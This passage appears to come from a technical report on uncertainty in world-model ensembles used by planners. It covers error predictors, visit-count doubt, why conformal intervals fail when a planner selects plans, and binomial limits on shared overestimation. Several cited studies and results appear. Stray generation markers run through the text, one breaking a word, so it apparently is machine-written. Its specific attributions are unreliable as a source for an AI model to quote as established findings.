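Suppose the main model's squared error near some input averages 4 on held-out records, and repeated measurements give a noise variance $a(x)$ of 1. The estimate of epistemic uncertainty is then 4 − 1 = 3, even if the ensemble members agree perfectly. In a deterministic simulator, $a(x)$ is zero. If the noise is about equal everywhere, a planner that only needs a ranking can leave $a(x)$ out.

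An error predictor can reveal shared error in situations like those it was trained on, as can the extra network of Bahl and colleagues and the C3 network for robot video. In other situations the predictor extrapolates, and a planner that subtracts $u(x)$ will favor plans whose error the predictor underestimates.

The choice of held-out data can reduce the first problem. If a developer holds out random moments from the same recordings, the error predictor is trained only on small errors in familiar states. If the developer instead holds out all the recordings of one policy, trains the world model on the rest, and repeats this for each policy, the error predictor is also trained on errors that occur when behaviour changes. It still gets no data on changes larger than those between the recorded policies.

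The doubt that Wen and colleagues assign to each transition depends on recorded experience instead. In the simplest case, a table with a separate entry for each state and action, their doubt after $N$ recorded visits is

$$u=\frac{W}{W+N}.$$

With a prior weight $W$ of 2, doubt is 0.2 after eight visits and 0.01 after 198. A combination of state and action that never occurred has a doubt of 1, even if the state and the action have each occurred in other combinations. Wen and colleagues prove that their training, which pulls unsupported evidence towards zero, works when every combination has its own entry. For networks, which share parameters between situations, they support this claim with experiments.

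Some of the experiments compare learned doubt with ensembles. One tested whether each measure was higher in a room of a simulated maze that had stayed sealed during training than in familiar parts. On the same kind of detection score as in the earlier image tests, where 0.5 is chance, learned doubt scored 0.77 with a DreamerV3 model, a latent ensemble 0.33 and an ensemble of three separately trained world models 0.21. The ensembles disagreed *less* in the new room, apparently because its walls looked familiar. When random actions replaced the real ones in four other tasks, doubt rose by 30% to 133%, while the latent ensemble's disagreement changed by less than 10%. With some other world models, the ensemble responded much more strongly, but still less than doubt did.

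Those trials tested for novelty. To test for error, Wen and colleagues dropped the least trusted fifth of predictions, comparing only predictions equally far into a rollout. This removed 11.0% of the error on average over ten runs, compared with 3.6% when they used the predictions' entropy to choose which to drop. They did not include an ensemble in that comparison. The effect on decisions was also modest. In Crafter, a survival game, an agent that chose among eight imagined futures died 3.80 times per 1,000 steps when it weighted them by trust and 4.08 times when it did not, over 50 runs each.

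The formula for the table depends on the number of visits, not on the model's mistakes, so some errors remain. If a robot's representation doesn't distinguish ice from dry floor, 198 records of driving on dry floor lower the uncertainty about driving on ice to 0.01. Combining disagreement with distance from the data has a similar weakness, and it also made the ranking worse on the models that Vakalis held out.

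### Intervals of the wrong width

Conformal prediction uses errors on held-out cases to turn any prediction into an interval with a chosen coverage. For 90% coverage with 99 held-out cases, it sorts their absolute errors and takes the 90th smallest as the half-width of every new interval. If the new case and the 99 old ones are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 is equally likely, the new error is equally likely to have any rank among them, so the interval contains the true value at least 90% of the time. This holds even if the model is badly wrong, and for any distribution of errors. A common variant divides each error by the predicted spread, so that the interval is wider where ensemble members disagree more.

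Singh tested a version of this, rescaling by horizon, and explains why the guarantee depends on the number of whole episodes rather than time steps. Successive steps of one recording have similar errors, so a thousand of them may amount to a single case. With $n$ calibration episodes and no ties, coverage lies between the target and the target plus $1/(n+1)$, so keeping it within ten percentage points of the target takes at least nine episodes.

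A planner breaks exchangeability because it chooses plans instead of drawing them at random. Suppose all plans have true values between 0 and 5, and the model's error is at most 1 for 95% of them, but it overrates the other 5% by 10. A developer draws 99 plans at random for calibration, and five of them are overrated by 10. The 90th smallest error is then at most 1, and we can assume it is exactly 1. For a new plan drawn at random, an interval of plus or minus 1 contains the true value about 95% of the time, which exceeds the 90% target.

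Now the planner draws 100 plans and picks the one with the highest prediction. Every overrated plan has a prediction of at least 10 and every other plan has one of at most 6, so the planner picks an overrated plan whenever it draws one. The chance of drawing at least one is $1-0.95^{100}$, or 99.4%, so coverage for the chosen plan is 0.6%. Subtracting the half-width from every prediction doesn't help, since it lowers them all equally. Dividing errors by the spread doesn't help either if the members agree on the overrated plans.

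The developer can restore the guarantee by treating each full run of the planner as one case. This means running the planner on 99 separate problems, carrying out the plan it chooses for each, and calibrating on the errors of those plans. In the example, nearly all of these errors are 10, so the interval becomes wide enough. The guarantee holds for the next problem if it comes from the same source and the models and planner stay the same. If the planner starts using the new intervals to choose its plans, the developer has to calibrate again. The procedure requires the true value of each chosen plan, as does a direct test of the models.

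### A test for a given set of models

The developer should base the test on the tasks and starting situations the system will face, how far ahead it will plan, and how many candidates it will search. The developer should also decide how large an overestimate matters, and record all of this before seeing the results. Singh did this for most comparisons, and reports that one early rule pointed to the wrong regime because it used the training horizon instead of the horizon the claim was about.

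The developer then holds out whole policies or regions of the state space and trains the models on the rest. A random split of time steps is too easy a test, because each held-out step has near-copies in the training set. Singh scored retrained models of the walking robot on both training and held-out episodes. The ratio of error to spread was about the same on both at one step, but at 100 steps it was 35% lower on the training episodes, so testing on those episodes would have made the spread look better than it was.

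Next, the planner optimises against the models, with the same search budget and cautious score as in real use. Most studies skip this step. Lu, Ball and colleagues did replay policies that exploited their models, but those policies had been trained without a penalty.

The developer then runs the chosen plans in a trusted reference, such as the real system or a simulator whose accuracy has been checked for this purpose. Each member should predict the plan's value from its own rollout. If outcomes are random, one run isn't enough to establish a plan's true value. For example, if returns have a standard deviation of 2, the average of 16 runs still has a standard error of 0.5.

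To report ranking, the developer should also run some of the plans the planner rejected, and compute the correlation between disagreement and error among plans from the same starting situation. Pooling easy and hard situations can make a useless ranking look good. To report sizing, the developer should give the ratio of error to spread separately for random plans and for chosen ones. The difference between the two ratios shows how much the planner's search has undone any tuning on random plans.

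The most important figure is the share of trials in which *every* member overestimated the chosen plan, because those are exactly the cases in which the worst-case floor fails. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no such case in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper limit of

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

For 100 trials this is 0.0295, or about 3%. The table adds other outcomes, with the limits for one and three failures calculated the same way from the binomial distribution.

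| Independent trials | Trials in which every member overestimated | 95% upper limit on the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 26% |
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 100 | 1 | 4.7% |
| 100 | 3 | 7.6% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.3% |

A 3% limit still allows frequent failures, even if the trials recorded none. If the true rate were 3% and a robot made 50 independent plans a day, the floor would fail at least once on 78% of days. The trials also have to be independent. If a hundred plans come from ten warehouse layouts, and plans in the same layout succeed or fail together, the developer has only ten independent trials and the limit rises to 26%.

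The limit applies only to the tested distribution of tasks, with these models, this planner and this search budget. A planner that searches ten times as many candidates needs a new test. If the developer adjusts the penalty after seeing the failures, the new penalty also needs a new test, because the old trials influenced the choice.

Few ensembles would pass with no failures. Even the ideal ensemble of five described earlier, whose members all overestimate a random plan one time in six, would fail about 17 times in 100 trials before any search. A set of five with no failures must therefore lean towards pessimism or benefit from the tolerance for small overestimates. The developer should also report how large the overestimates were and how much the chosen plans earned compared with those of a single model, because a floor that often fails by 0.1 may be more useful than one that rarely fails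 by 50.

### When no trusted reference exists

The members' predictions can't reveal a shared error without a reference to compare them with, as Afrin and Shihab proved for judges. The remaining options are to find partial substitutes for the truth or to reduce how much depends on it.

Held-out recordings are one substitute, since their returns are known. Suppose a log contains 400 complete runs of policies that the models never trained on. The developer can sort them into 20 groups of 20, let the planner pick the run with the highest floor in each group, and compare that floor with the recorded return. If the groups are independent and no return falls below its floor, the upper limit on the failure rate is 14%. This test captures only a little of the planner's selection, because the planner chooses among 20 runs instead of searching thousands of plans, and because somebody had already been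 willing to try all 400 runs.

A developer can also create a gap in the training data on purpose. In the cart example, this would mean removing every record of contact with the wall, retraining the set and using it to plan where the wall matters. The removed records then show what the models should have predicted. If all the retrained models confidently predict that the cart will pass through the wall, agreement among members is poor evidence that the original set has no similar gap. If they disagree, the result is encouraging only for gaps of that kind, and it applies to the retrained models rather than the originals.

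On a real machine, the system can carry out the first few steps of a plan, compare the outcome with each ensemble member's prediction, and stop if the outcome falls outside the range of those predictions. This limits the harm from errors that appear early, but it can't prevent harm from a plan that goes as predicted until an irreversible last step.

Searching fewer candidate plans also reduces the planner's exposure to model errors. Going from 1,000 candidates to 10 lowers Afrin and Shihab's bound on the expected overestimate by 42%, although the planner may then miss good plans. Limiting the candidates to small changes from recorded behaviour keeps more of them in regions the data cover, but a candidate could still reach a cliff just beyond the last record.
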